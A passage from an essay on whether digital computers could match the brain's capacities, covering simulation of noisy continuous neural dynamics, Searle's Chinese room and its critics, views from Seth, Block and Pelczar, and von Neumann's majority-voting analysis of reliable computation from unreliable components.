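If a brain fails one of these conditions, Gandy's proof doesn't apply to it, but the brain could still be computable. A cup of tea cools smoothly, for example, and its cooling is computable. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical computation*, also deny that the four principles cover every possible computing machine. One published counterexample is a computer that uses the slowing of time by gravity to let someone receive the result of an endless calculation after a finite wait. Nothing like that happens in a brain, so the counterexample is more of a problem for Gandy's thesis than for Turing's argument.

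Two of the doubtful conditions are fairly easy to do without. If neurons have no common clock, a program can advance the simulation in steps much shorter than a spike, or keep a list of events in the order they occur. If the brain involves chance, the computer can have a source of chance too. Turing suggested a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, and added that a machine could simply appear random to anyone who didn't know how it worked.

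Chance devices also provide an answer to Eddington. A simulation cannot predict whether a particular synapse will release its chemical this time, but it can make the simulated synapse do so with the same probability. That is enough if we want a machine with a person's abilities rather than a prediction of what one person will say. A truly random process that ran forever would almost certainly produce a sequence that no Turing machine could generate. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physical computation argues that a random sequence isn't the solution to a problem, so a brain that produced one would not be computing more than a computer can.

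### Continuous quantities

Continuity is harder to deal with. Turing never claimed that the brain is a digital computer. According to *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* (2022), he wrote in 1948 that brains are probably continuous machines, though "very similar to much discrete machinery". In 1950 he said that the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine, because a small error in the information about the size of an impulse arriving at a neuron may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse.

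Turing replied with the example of a differential analyser, a machine that solves equations using smoothly varying quantities such as the rotation of shafts. If asked for the value of pi, it will give an answer that is slightly off, by an amount that varies from one occasion to the next. A digital computer couldn't predict the analyser's exact answer, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

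The computer in this example matches the analyser's answers to within the analyser's own variation, without copying the rotation of any shaft, so nobody relying on those answers could notice a difference. We can treat a neuron similarly, but we also have to follow a quantity through time.

Suppose a neuron's voltage is 10 millivolts above its resting level and leaks away with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. With no further input, the equation for the extra voltage *V* is

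d*V*/d*t* = −*V*/20

where *t* is in milliseconds. The exact solution after 20 milliseconds is 10/*e*, or about 3.68 millivolts. A digital computer can approximate this by subtracting a twentieth of the remaining voltage every millisecond, which gives about 3.59. If it uses steps a tenth as long and subtracts a two-hundredth each time, it gets 3.67. The error falls from about 0.09 to 0.01 millivolts, and shorter steps would reduce it further.

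If the random opening and closing of channels makes the real voltage wander by 0.2 millivolts, even the cruder simulation is closer to the exact solution than the neuron itself usually is. Over a range of 100 millivolts, the rest of the cell could then respond differently to only about 500 levels at any moment, and nine binary digits are enough to record the level.

An error smaller than the noise can still matter. Noise pushes the voltage up about as often as down, whereas the cruder simulation always lets it leak away slightly too fast. A neuron near its threshold would therefore fire a little less often than it should, and if every simulated neuron had the same fault, the network might behave differently. So the computer has to match the average behaviour and the pattern of the noise, as well as keep its errors within the noise's limits. Programmers can test for this by shortening the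 steps and checking whether the results change.

Small differences can also grow. Turing remarked in 1950 that displacing one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. If brains are that sensitive, a simulation will drift away from the brain it started from, however short its time steps are. But the brain itself, restarted from the same state with different noise, would also drift away from its earlier course. We don't usually think that people lose the ability to reason when a few ion channels happen to open at a different moment. A simulation has the capacity if it follows a course that such a brain could well have taken.

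A digital computer might not be enough if the brain used the exact values of its continuous quantities, but this is unlikely because the brain's cells are warm and noisy. In theory, an exact value can hold an unlimited amount of information. The length of a metal rod in metres could have a 1 in its *n*th binary place if the *n*th Turing machine halts and a 0 if it doesn't, and anyone who could read all the digits could then solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve. But beyond about the thirty-third binary place, the digits stand for lengths smaller than an atom. According to the encyclopedia, there is no evidence that anyone can measure or prepare a quantity with unlimited precision, and actual analogue computers need only approximate values.

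Nothing may really be continuous. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak discuss computer pioneer Konrad Zuse's hypothesis that the physical universe is itself a computer. If it were a digital computer, exact simulation might be possible, but there is little evidence that it is. Turing's argument is stronger without this hypothesis, since approximate simulation is enough if the brain tolerates its own noise.

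### Three claims that must all hold

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish three claims: that the brain's relevant dynamics are computable, that simulating them is tractable on hardware people could build, and that the simulation preserves the organisation on which mental states depend. They are writing about consciousness, but anyone who argues that a computer could have human capacities because it could simulate a brain needs the same three claims.

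The usual argument that a digital computer could simulate the brain treats the brain as a classical system, in which delicate quantum effects play no special part in thinking. Chandaria and colleagues cite a calculation by the physicist Max Tegmark that such effects in the brain would vanish within 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neural activity takes at least 10⁻³ seconds. If so, the effects vanish at least ten billion times too quickly to influence thinking, and standard numerical methods can simulate what remains. Penrose and others dispute this, and some also argue from Gödel's theorem that human reasoning goes beyond any algorithm. Chandaria and colleagues consider it an open question whether a digital computer could simulate the brain, although the mainstream view is that it could.

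The second claim can be false even if the first is true. A full classical description of 300 interacting quantum particles with two states each can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thinking depended on quantum effects among even that many particles, a digital computer might be unable to simulate it in practice, even if it could in principle. A classical brain would be much easier to simulate, but the computing power needed would still depend heavily on how much detail the program has to include.

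On the third claim, Chandaria and colleagues compare a hurricane with a pocket calculator. A simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet, as Searle points out, but a simulated calculator that displays 4 when someone types 2 + 2 has really added the numbers. Whether a simulation reproduces something depends on the level at which that thing exists. A simulation preserves the pattern of information processing but not the material, so it reproduces arithmetic but not rain.

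A computer that simulates arithmetic does arithmetic, whereas one that simulates rain produces no water. Many cognitive capacities look more like arithmetic in this respect. If a simulated brain was given a telephone number and repeated it correctly when asked the next morning, it would have actually stored and retrieved the number. To perceive a room, the simulation would also need a camera or some other connection to the room. If understanding a sentence requires experience or a living body, as some philosophers hold, a simulation might lack that understanding even if it gave all the right answers.

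The three claims also have to be true of the same simulation. A program that tracks only spikes might run on an affordable computer but leave out the drifting chemicals that help a network learn. A program that tracks every molecule would be much more likely to preserve what matters, but perhaps nobody could ever run it. Someone who defends tractability with the first program and preservation with the second hasn't shown that any digital computer could do the job. The best case for simulation is that some level of detail in between is coarse enough to compute and fine enough to keep the capacity. A coarse simulation is plainly enough for storing a number, but nobody yet knows how much detail is needed for learning a language as a child does.

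If there were no such grain for some capacity, a digital computer might still have it by working differently from the brain. Turing didn't expect the right program to come from copying a brain neuron by neuron. He thought the process would be closer to teaching, and that we might succeed without understanding the result, much as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination.

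## The case that only some kinds of machine could do it

John Searle thought that no program, whether it simulated a brain neuron by neuron or came from teaching, could give a machine understanding just by being run. But he answered "obviously, yes" to the question of whether a machine could think, because we are such machines ourselves. He thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too, and that perhaps something with quite different chemistry could. He called that second possibility an empirical question, like whether anything other than chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis.

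Searle held that a machine could have a mind only if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's. *Can Computers Think?* explains this with engines. If a petrol engine drives a car at 75 miles an hour, a diesel engine that does the same must have at least as much power, but it needn't burn petrol. The condition requires only that whatever produces a mind be able to produce one, and Searle himself calls it trivial. His important claim is a separate one, that running a program never provides those powers.

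### The Chinese room

Searle's target was "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how we understand them. He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate it, they infer that he didn't. Schank's program could do the same because it stored information about restaurants.

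Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He follows the rules to work out which symbols to hand out in response to the ones he receives. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand any Chinese. If people give him stories and questions in English, he answers equally well, but he understands them. In the Chinese case he has done everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, so he concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either.

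He later set out the argument as four premises in *Can Computers Think?*. "Syntax" here means the shapes and arrangement of symbols, and "semantics" means what the symbols are about.

1. Brains cause minds.
2. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
3. A program consists entirely of syntax.
4. Minds have semantic contents.

The last three imply that no program is enough by itself to produce a mind. Together with the first, they imply that brains don't produce minds just by running programs.

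An obvious objection is that a running program is always a physical process in a machine, and the machine has causal powers. Searle replies that the program contributes only the power to produce its own next step. Any other power belongs to the particular hardware, and the same program could run on hardware without that power, such as a set of water pipes, or a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. This is a good reply if understanding takes more than the right series of steps, which his opponents deny.

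Searle also concedes that a system could have human capacities in some area without any intentionality, the technical name for the way a thought is about something. His example is an adding machine, which can calculate although its numerals mean nothing to it. So the Chinese room doesn't identify any task that a digital computer can't perform. The argument bears on whether a machine can remember or reason only if those capacities require states that mean something to the machine itself. Someone who thinks a machine remembers a telephone number if it gives the right number the next morning can accept most of what Searle says.

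### The replies to Searle

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, neither would the system.

This doesn't follow, because a part of a man can have a property that he lacks. His heart weighs about 300 grams, for example, and he doesn't. Searle's better argument is that the man knows the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas nothing in the supposed Chinese system connects a symbol with anything except other symbols. He adds that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand too, since we can describe digestion in those terms. A defender could reply that stomachs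 don't answer questions about restaurants, but would then be treating good answers as proof of understanding, which Searle's example was meant to challenge.

The robot reply is meant to supply the missing connection with hamburgers by having the computer control a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that symbol manipulation isn't enough, since they have added causal relations with the world. Then he imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the man's symbols now come from the camera, and others move the arms, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to manipulate.

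The man's ignorance is weaker evidence here. A neuron in the visual part of the brain doesn't know that its signals come from the eyes, yet the person sees. Suppose one of the robot's symbols occurs when a hamburger is in front of the camera, and it guides the robot's hand to the hamburger. It is at least reasonable to say that this symbol is about hamburgers, even though the man doesn't know it.

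Other critics proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the program with water pipes that have one connection for each synapse. A man turns the taps according to a rule book, and Chinese answers come out. Searle thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese, because they reproduce only the pattern of the firings and leave out the brain's power to produce mental states. But the pipes are a mechanism that replaces the brain's parts one for one, at least as far as the firings go. Anyone who agrees with Searle should therefore be able to say what else a synapse contributes, and Searle himself says only that it is a matter of biology.

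The "many mansions" reply is that even if present computers lack the causal powers needed for a mind, engineers will eventually build devices that have them. Searle accepts this but objects that it changes the subject. Strong AI was the precise claim that the right program is enough for a mind, and the reply replaces it with the claim that something artificial will be enough, which he never denied.

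### Simulation and duplication

Searle's point that a simulated storm makes nothing wet is part of his general argument that simulating a thing doesn't duplicate it. Nobody expects a simulation of lactation to produce milk, so he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. Searle would reply to the counterexample of the simulated calculator that when a computer prints "4", it has no idea that "4" means 4, and that people supply the meaning. He thinks the phrase "information processing" makes this easy to miss, because computers don't process information if that requires knowing what the information means, and if it doesn't, thermostats and rainstorms process information too.

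Ten years after the Chinese room, Searle went further in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, arguing that something is a computer only because somebody treats its physical states as 0s and 1s. A carburettor, by contrast, is a carburettor because of its physical effects, which is why nobody claims you can make one out of pigeons. On the textbook definition of a computer, he says, the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If he is right, someone who calls the brain a digital computer hasn't stated any fact about the brain.

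The wall is not a convincing example. On a real word processor, pressing a different key would have produced a different letter, but nothing comparable is true of a pattern that someone picks out in a wall afterwards. Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computing could exclude walls, but insists that somebody would still have to interpret the physical states as symbols. He may be right about the meaning of "4", but the point is less clearly true of the machine's workings, since a latch flips when a pulse arrives whether or not anybody reads it as a digit. Searle still accepts that a digital computer can simulate the brain, so his disagreement with Turing is about what the result would be rather than how it would behave.

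### The Churchlands and brain-like machines

In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agree that Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they reject his argument. They say his premise that "syntax is not enough for semantics" is almost the same as his conclusion, so he can't simply assume it. They think the room makes the premise feel obvious without giving a reason to believe it.

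They illustrate this with a parallel argument about light. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. An imagined critic replies that electricity and magnetism are forces, and that forces alone are not enough for light. To prove it, the critic has a man wave a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. The waves are there, but the man is moving the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see them.

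The Churchlands' analogy with light shows that a thought experiment can make a true theory look absurd, but not that manipulating symbols can produce understanding. Maxwell could calculate the speed of electromagnetic waves from his equations, and it matched the measured speed of light. Nobody has a comparable theory of how symbols get their meaning. The Churchlands say that only further research could settle the question about minds, as with light.

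They doubt for practical reasons that machines working by explicit rules for symbols will ever think, though they grant that such a machine could in principle compute any rule-governed function. Progress with these machines slowed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Programs took far longer to recognise objects than a real visual system does, even though signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. Programs also needed enormous stores of knowledge, and finding the relevant item in time became harder as the stores grew.

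The Churchlands expected more from networks that process many signals at once. Their example has three layers of simple units. Each unit in the middle layer multiplies every signal it receives by the strength of the connection and adds up the results. For instance, signals of 0.5 and 0.8 arriving through connections with strengths of 0.6 and −0.25 give a total of 0.30 − 0.20, or 0.10. All the units in a layer do this at the same time, so a hundred million of them take no longer than four. Training adjusts the strengths until the network gives the right outputs for a set of examples, so nobody has to write down a rule. The network also keeps working if it loses some connections. The Churchlands thought that such machines would be better at tasks like spotting a predator in a confusing scene, while conventional computers would remain better at long chains of calculation.

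Searle also answered this by imagining a gymnasium full of people, organised as a parallel network, who together produce Chinese answers though none of them understands Chinese. The Churchlands reply that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English either. They add that a fair simulation would require at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They assume Searle doesn't mean that an artificial mind must have all of the brain's causal powers, such as smelling bad when it rots, which would be like requiring an aeroplane to lay eggs. They think experiments will have to show which of those powers matter.

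So Searle and the Churchlands compare the brain with different things. Searle compares it with any system considered only as something that runs a program, and no improvement in speed or design could change his verdict. The Churchlands compare it with one design of machine and judge that design by its performance, so better performance would count against their view. They also name another design they expect to do better.

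These comparisons have since become harder to keep apart, because most artificial neural networks are now programs running on digital computers. The Churchlands claimed that networks would escape Searle's argument even if it were sound, because they don't work by following rules for symbols. That is true of a network built out of physical parts, but a digital computer runs a network by multiplying and adding numerals according to rules, and the man in the room could do the same calculations on paper. If Searle's argument works against Schank's program, it also works against a network run as a program. The Churchlands' complaint about slowness no longer applies to digital computers in general, since those running networks can now recognise objects in photographs in a fraction of a second.

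### Skills, bodies and organisms

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised rule-following programs in a 1972 book. According to the Churchlands, he argued that such programs lacked the vast background knowledge that people have but can't put into words, and the common sense to draw on the relevant part of it as circumstances change. Like Searle, he didn't deny that an artificial system of some kind might think.

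Dreyfus thought that much of this background was skill rather than a collection of facts, and that we have it because we have bodies and needs. For example, an experienced driver slows down when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may follow, and seems to do so without consulting a list of rules. A programmer could write a rule for this, but it would need exceptions for motorways and for plastic bags that look like balls, and then further rules about when the exceptions apply.

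This is a strong argument against trying to write all the rules by hand, and the slow progress of the following years supported it. It is weaker against networks that learn from examples, because they don't need such a list either. It also doesn't rule out digital computers. If common sense requires a body, a computer could control a robot, and Dreyfus would have to show that the robot couldn't learn the skill through practice.

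In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made the more sweeping claim that only organisms can have general intelligence. They argued that it depends on noticing new affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a situation presents to someone with a goal. A screwdriver can turn a screw, but it can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Nobody can list all its possible uses in advance, so they concluded that an algorithm can't handle them.

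It is plausible that nobody could write the list, but the rest doesn't obviously follow. A program can add without containing a list of sums, and a program that could work out what happens when a thin, rigid object goes under a lid might similarly discover a use its programmers never thought of. A defender could reply that the programmers have already decided what the program can represent. But an animal also starts with limited senses and a nervous system it didn't choose. To show that only organisms can find new affordances, the defender needs to identify something about being alive that a programmed machine can't share.

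### What living matter might contribute

The philosopher Ned Block thinks that machines without the brain's chemistry might be missing something needed for sentience. In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. In a response quoted in Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Block pointed out that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and he said we would be foolish to suppose this was unimportant.

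Block developed the idea in a 2025 paper. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), he distinguishes computational processes, which play certain causal roles, from the "subcomputational" processes that realise those roles. For example, the ring of neurons and the electronic latch could play the same role in holding a telephone number in mind, but only the ring would do so by releasing chemicals at synapses. Block argues that theories of consciousness have neglected the possibility that such biological details are necessary. He admits that the details could be described as smaller computations, but he thinks that at some lower level the processes are no longer computational.

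Every creature we are sure is conscious has electrochemical signalling. That is a reason for caution, but the signalling may not be what matters, since all those creatures also evolved, contain water and consist of cells. Pelczar contrasts Block's proposal with the philosopher Rosa Cao's view that biology matters because nothing else could perform the same functions. For Block, biology contributes something beyond any function. A machine without that contribution might then behave exactly as we do, which would make the proposal hard to test. So even if Block is right about consciousness, a machine without the right chemistry could have every capacity that shows in behaviour.

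The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), distinguishes intelligence, which he takes to be about what a system does, from consciousness, which he takes to be about what it experiences, if anything. He doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and suspects that only living things are conscious. But he doesn't claim that a conscious artefact is impossible, and he allows that life might not have to be carbon-based.

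One of Seth's reasons is that people can separate a computer's program from its hardware, but perhaps not a brain's activity from the brain. The same program gives the same result on different computers because each machine keeps correcting errors, so that 1s remain 1s. This correction takes a lot of energy as programs grow, and brains use very little. Seth concludes that if brains compute at all, they probably do it in a way that depends on their particular material. Electronic circuits can also depend on physical details that a circuit diagram doesn't show. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to design circuits on reconfigurable chips, and some of them worked only with certain distances between the components and the power supply, or only at certain room temperatures.

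This is good evidence that brains don't work like conventional computers, but Turing never claimed that they did. A simulation of a brain could still include the details that matter, just as a simulation of Thompson's chips could include their temperature and layout. The brain simulation would use more energy than a brain. Seth accepts that such a simulation is possible, at least approximately, and denies only that we can assume it would be conscious.

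His more positive argument is about staying alive. He thinks the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and uses the errors to improve its predictions. Many of these predictions are about the inside of the body, and they serve to control things like blood pressure rather than to find out about the world. Seth suggests this is why emotions feel good or bad, instead of presenting us with objects as vision does. The control extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but doesn't make itself. If the processes behind our experience can't be separated from this self-production, a computer that only runs a model of them might not be conscious.

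The connection between emotion and bodily control is plausible, but the step to self-production is less certain. A heating system could predict a building's temperature and keep it steady without rebuilding its own boiler, and Seth would have to show that the rebuilding makes the difference to experience. Kleiner's commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material and unexpected abilities in very simple systems. It concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what could be conscious.

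Seth is much less sceptical about intelligence. He says intelligence is mostly about doing things, so an accurate enough simulation may count as real intelligence, and that computers do play chess, or a version of it. He leaves open the possibility that some kinds of intelligence depend on biological organisation that no simulation could match well enough, but he calls this the more provocative suggestion and offers less support for it. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel finds that some views in this family do depend on such a claim, because they hold that familiar kinds of computer can't achieve some crucial type or degree of function or behaviour. Somebody could show such a view to be wrong by building a computer that achieves it.

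### Matching only the inputs and outputs

Michael Pelczar defends something close to the opposite view. He argues that any system with the same input-output properties as your brain has the same beliefs, desires and intelligence as you, however it works inside. The inputs are the states of the neurons that receive signals from the body, and the outputs are the states of the neurons that send signals back to it. A machine would have to match how the outputs depend on all the inputs so far, which a program that only exchanges typed messages couldn't do. But an artificial network with completely different internal wiring could, and Pelczar accepts that an impossibly large lookup table could too.

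He gives two main arguments. The first is about causes:

- Our cognitive features are the ones directly responsible for the behaviour, and dispositions to behave, that we normally take as signs of a mind.
- The features directly responsible for these are the brain's input-output features.
- So our cognitive features are input-output features.

He includes dispositions because behaviour alone can mislead us. An atheist who plays a believer on stage says the same things as a real believer, but would say something different after the play.

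The other argument is about evolution. Natural selection favoured brains mainly because they made bodies behave in useful ways, and their internal wiring mattered mainly through its effect on behaviour. Natural selection also favoured brains mainly for cognitive traits such as memory and planning. Pelczar concludes that these traits are the brain's input-output properties, by which it governs behaviour.

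Both arguments rely on a questionable step. Doyle's soda machine is disposed to release a soda when someone puts in two nickels, but the levers or relays inside cause the release. If we define cognition as whatever causes behaviour, then cognition may be the internal mechanism rather than the disposition. Pelczar allows that a particular belief might be a state of the whole brain, as long as its input-output properties are what make it a belief. That avoids the problem of whether dispositions cause behaviour, but he still needs a reason to think internal differences never affect whether something is a belief. He admits that the argument from evolution doesn't settle this.

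Pelczar considers some internal features that other philosophers have thought necessary. One is efficiency, since a machine that found every answer by a wasteful search might not seem intelligent. Pelczar replies that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to maintain their temperature, but they still maintain it. Another is reasoning, which requires some beliefs to depend on others. If you conclude that the sun is about to rise because the cock is crowing, your conclusion has to depend on your belief about the cock. Pelczar answers that one input-output state can depend on another in the same way. These replies are reasonable and shift the burden of proof, but they don't rule out that some internal feature is necessary.

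Pelczar identifies cognition with input-output properties that the brain has in itself, whatever body it controls and even if it controls none. Suppose surgeons disconnect the brain of a sane man called Joe and reconnect it to his body differently, so that he now acts as if he were insane. His brain hasn't changed, so Pelczar thinks that Joe is still sane and that minds are therefore not simply patterns of behaviour.

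He thinks cognitive properties are identical to input-output properties, but that conscious experience is something separate, connected to them by a law of nature. Someone could therefore accept his account of cognition and still agree with Seth that a computer with all our abilities might feel nothing. His account is harder to combine with Searle's, because Searle denies that such a computer would even have beliefs.

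### Five levels of description

Chandaria and colleagues distinguish five levels at which we can describe a system, which makes these disagreements easier to state. They devised the scheme for theories of consciousness, but it is also useful for asking what a machine would have to match to have a cognitive capacity.

- **Behavioural:** what the system does in response to its surroundings.
- **Computational:** the steps by which it gets from inputs to outputs.
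- **Intrinsic causal-structural:** which of its physical parts affect which others. A computer simulating a ring of three neurons can follow the ring's steps without containing three parts connected in a ring.
- **Organismic:** how it maintains itself, as a living body does.
- **Organism-environment:** how its body and its surroundings continually affect each other.

They treat theories about material, such as Block's, as restrictions on what could realise the other levels, not as a sixth level. The writers in this debate fit the scheme roughly as follows.

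| Author | What a machine must match to have our cognition | What it must match to be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Pelczar | Behavioural level, measured at the edges of the brain | The same, because of a law of nature |
| Churchland and Churchland | Computational level, probably with brain-like parallel processing | Much the same; they discuss "conscious intelligence" as one thing |
| Dreyfus | Organism-environment level, for common sense and skill | Not his main question |
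| Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman | Organismic level, for finding new affordances | Not their main question |
| Seth | Behavioural level, for most kinds of intelligence | Organismic level |
| Block | Not the subject of his 2025 argument | Possibly the brain's electrochemical material |
| Searle | For real understanding, the brain's causal powers, at a level he doesn't specify | The same |

The choice of level can matter as much as the evidence about a particular machine. When Chandaria and colleagues applied their method to current language models, they got probabilities of consciousness ranging from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which levels they assumed to be important and how they interpreted the evidence. They warn that these figures only illustrate how sensitive the method is to its assumptions.

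Suppose a digital computer simulates a Chinese speaker's brain and controls a robot that behaves just as the speaker would. Engineers then replace the computer with chips whose physical connections match the brain's. The robot's behaviour stays the same, so Pelczar would see no difference in its cognition. Someone who thinks causal structure matters would think the robot had become much more like a person. Seth would still want to know whether it maintained itself as a living thing does, and Block would want to know whether it used chemical signals. Searle would have to decide whether the chips had the brain's causal powers, and his Chinese room argument wouldn't help him, because the chips aren't running a program.

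## Whether the reliability of components matters

Chips connected like a Chinese speaker's brain would hardly ever make a mistake, whereas neurons often fail to respond to a signal or respond without one. This difference doesn't show that a brain is too noisy to be a mechanism, as some people conclude, or that a machine with more reliable parts must be able to do at least as much as a brain, as others do.

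A part that is reliable in the sense used here is dependable only if its error rate is also low. A fair die, for example, is reliable in this sense, but nobody should depend on it to roll a six. Engineers often call a part "unreliable" when they mean only that it makes many errors.

### Neurons as logical elements

In McCulloch and Pitts's model, a neuron fires if enough excitatory signals arrive together, unless an inhibitory signal prevents it. Suppose an animal needs to react when it sees a light with exactly one eye. One cell, excited by the left eye and inhibited by the right, fires for the left eye alone. A second does the reverse, and a third fires if either of them does. McCulloch writes in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that his 1943 paper with Pitts proved that such networks can process information in any way that somebody can specify finitely and unambiguously. With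 a memory such as a tape, they can compute any computable number.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, used these idealised neurons to describe the logic of a planned electronic computer. He said that telegraph relays or vacuum tubes could imitate them if one ignored complications such as changes in a neuron's threshold. Since computer designers borrowed this picture from a theory of the brain, the resemblance between brains and computers is not independent evidence that the brain is a computer.

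Logic of this kind is fragile. If one of the three cells in the example fails, the animal may miss the light. Von Neumann warned that any device has some chance of malfunctioning and that one error could spoil a computer's entire output. He hoped the machine could detect the most common faults and stop, or even correct them.

### Neurons, vacuum tubes and transistors

In *The Computer and the Brain*, von Neumann (1958) compared neurons with the electronic parts of his day. His figures are rough, and he used ten billion as the number of neurons.

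| | Neuron | Vacuum tube or early transistor |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond and recover | About 10⁻² seconds | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ seconds |
| Space per part | About 10⁻⁷ cubic centimetres | 10 to 100 cubic centimetres, for transistors |
| Power per part | About 10⁻⁹ watts | 5 to 10 watts for a tube, as little as 0.1 for a transistor |
| Precision | Two or three decimal digits | Ten to twelve digits in a large computation |

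Electronic parts were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons but used 100 million to a billion times as much space and power. Von Neumann concluded that a given volume of brain could perform about 10,000 times as many actions per second as the same volume of electronics. He expected large brains to do many things at once and large computers to do one thing after another. He added that one arrangement can't always replace the other, because some steps need the results of earlier ones.

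In his 1952 lectures, von Neumann calculated how reliable a computer's vacuum tubes had to be. A computer with 2,500 tubes, each acting once every five microseconds, performs about 1.4 × 10¹³ actions in eight hours. If any error could ruin the result, and the designers wanted only one error on average in that time, each action could fail with a probability of at most about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Transistors are now far smaller than neurons and use much less power than early transistors did. Nvidia's H100, a chip for running artificial neural networks, has 80 billion transistors and draws up to 700 watts. That is about 9 × 10⁻⁹ watts per transistor, only nine times von Neumann's figure for a neuron. But a neuron does much more than a transistor, and von Neumann thought it might be fairer to count synapses. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses that runs on 20 watts uses about 1/40,000 as much power per synapse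 as the chip uses per transistor.

### How a majority vote controls error

Even rare errors matter if they accumulate. Suppose that each time a spike goes round the ring of neurons that helped to store a telephone number, there is a 1 in 200 chance that the element switches from on to off, or from off to on. In lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed what happens to such a memory. If the chance of error in each cycle is ε, the probability that the element is still right after *s* cycles is

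½ + ½(1 − 2ε)*ˢ*

After 100 cycles, or a second and a half, the probability that a given element is right is about 68%. If the elements fail independently, the chance that all twenty-eight are right is about 1 in 43,000. After half a minute the stored number is completely lost, because each element is as likely to be wrong as right. The computer scientist Peter Gács (1986) concluded more generally that information stored anywhere in a noisy computation decays unless something actively maintains it.

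Von Neumann proposed to maintain reliability by voting. Three copies of a signal, each wrong with probability η, enter a majority element, which should output the value that at least two of them carry. The element itself errs with probability ε.

If the copies err independently, the probability that exactly two are wrong is 3η²(1 − η), and the probability that all three are wrong is η³. So the majority is wrong with probability

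3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³

The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the element works, or if the majority is right and the element errs. Adding these two probabilities gives the new error rate:

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The designer can repeat the procedure with three such outputs, and so on. The table starts with signals that are wrong 20% of the time and compares a fairly good element with a poor one.

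| Rounds of voting | Error if ε = 0.01 | Error if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.302 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.354 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.372 |

With the better element, the error settles where η′ equals η. One solution of that equation is always η = ½, a useless signal. Dividing it out leaves

(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0

and the smaller root is

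η = ½[1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))]

For ε = 0.01 this is about 0.0103. Voting removes nearly all of the inherited error, and the remaining error is mostly the chance that the last element fails. More voting cannot bring the error probability of a single output line below ε, because nothing checks the last element.

If ε is more than 1/6, the expression under the square root is negative, so the error can settle only at ½. The 1/6 comes from the behavior of signals that are already almost useless, with η near ½. A perfect vote multiplies such a signal's small advantage over a coin toss by 1.5, and the element's own errors multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, that is, if ε is less than 1/6.

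A computation also needs elements whose inputs carry different messages. An error in any of the three inputs may spoil the output, so the output's error rate can be as high as ε + 3η. In his full construction, von Neumann had the network vote on three copies of each message before every working step. He required that the error rate be no higher after both stages than before them, which is possible only if ε is below about 0.0073. Voting can therefore preserve a message when ε = 0.01, but his construction doesn't guarantee that a whole computation will be reliable at that rate.

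The construction also needs an impractical number of elements, because each additional step in the longest chain roughly triples the total. A calculation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Claude Shannon (1958) compared the problem of unreliable parts to the old question of who watches the watchman, since the parts that count the votes are unreliable too.

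### Multiplexing

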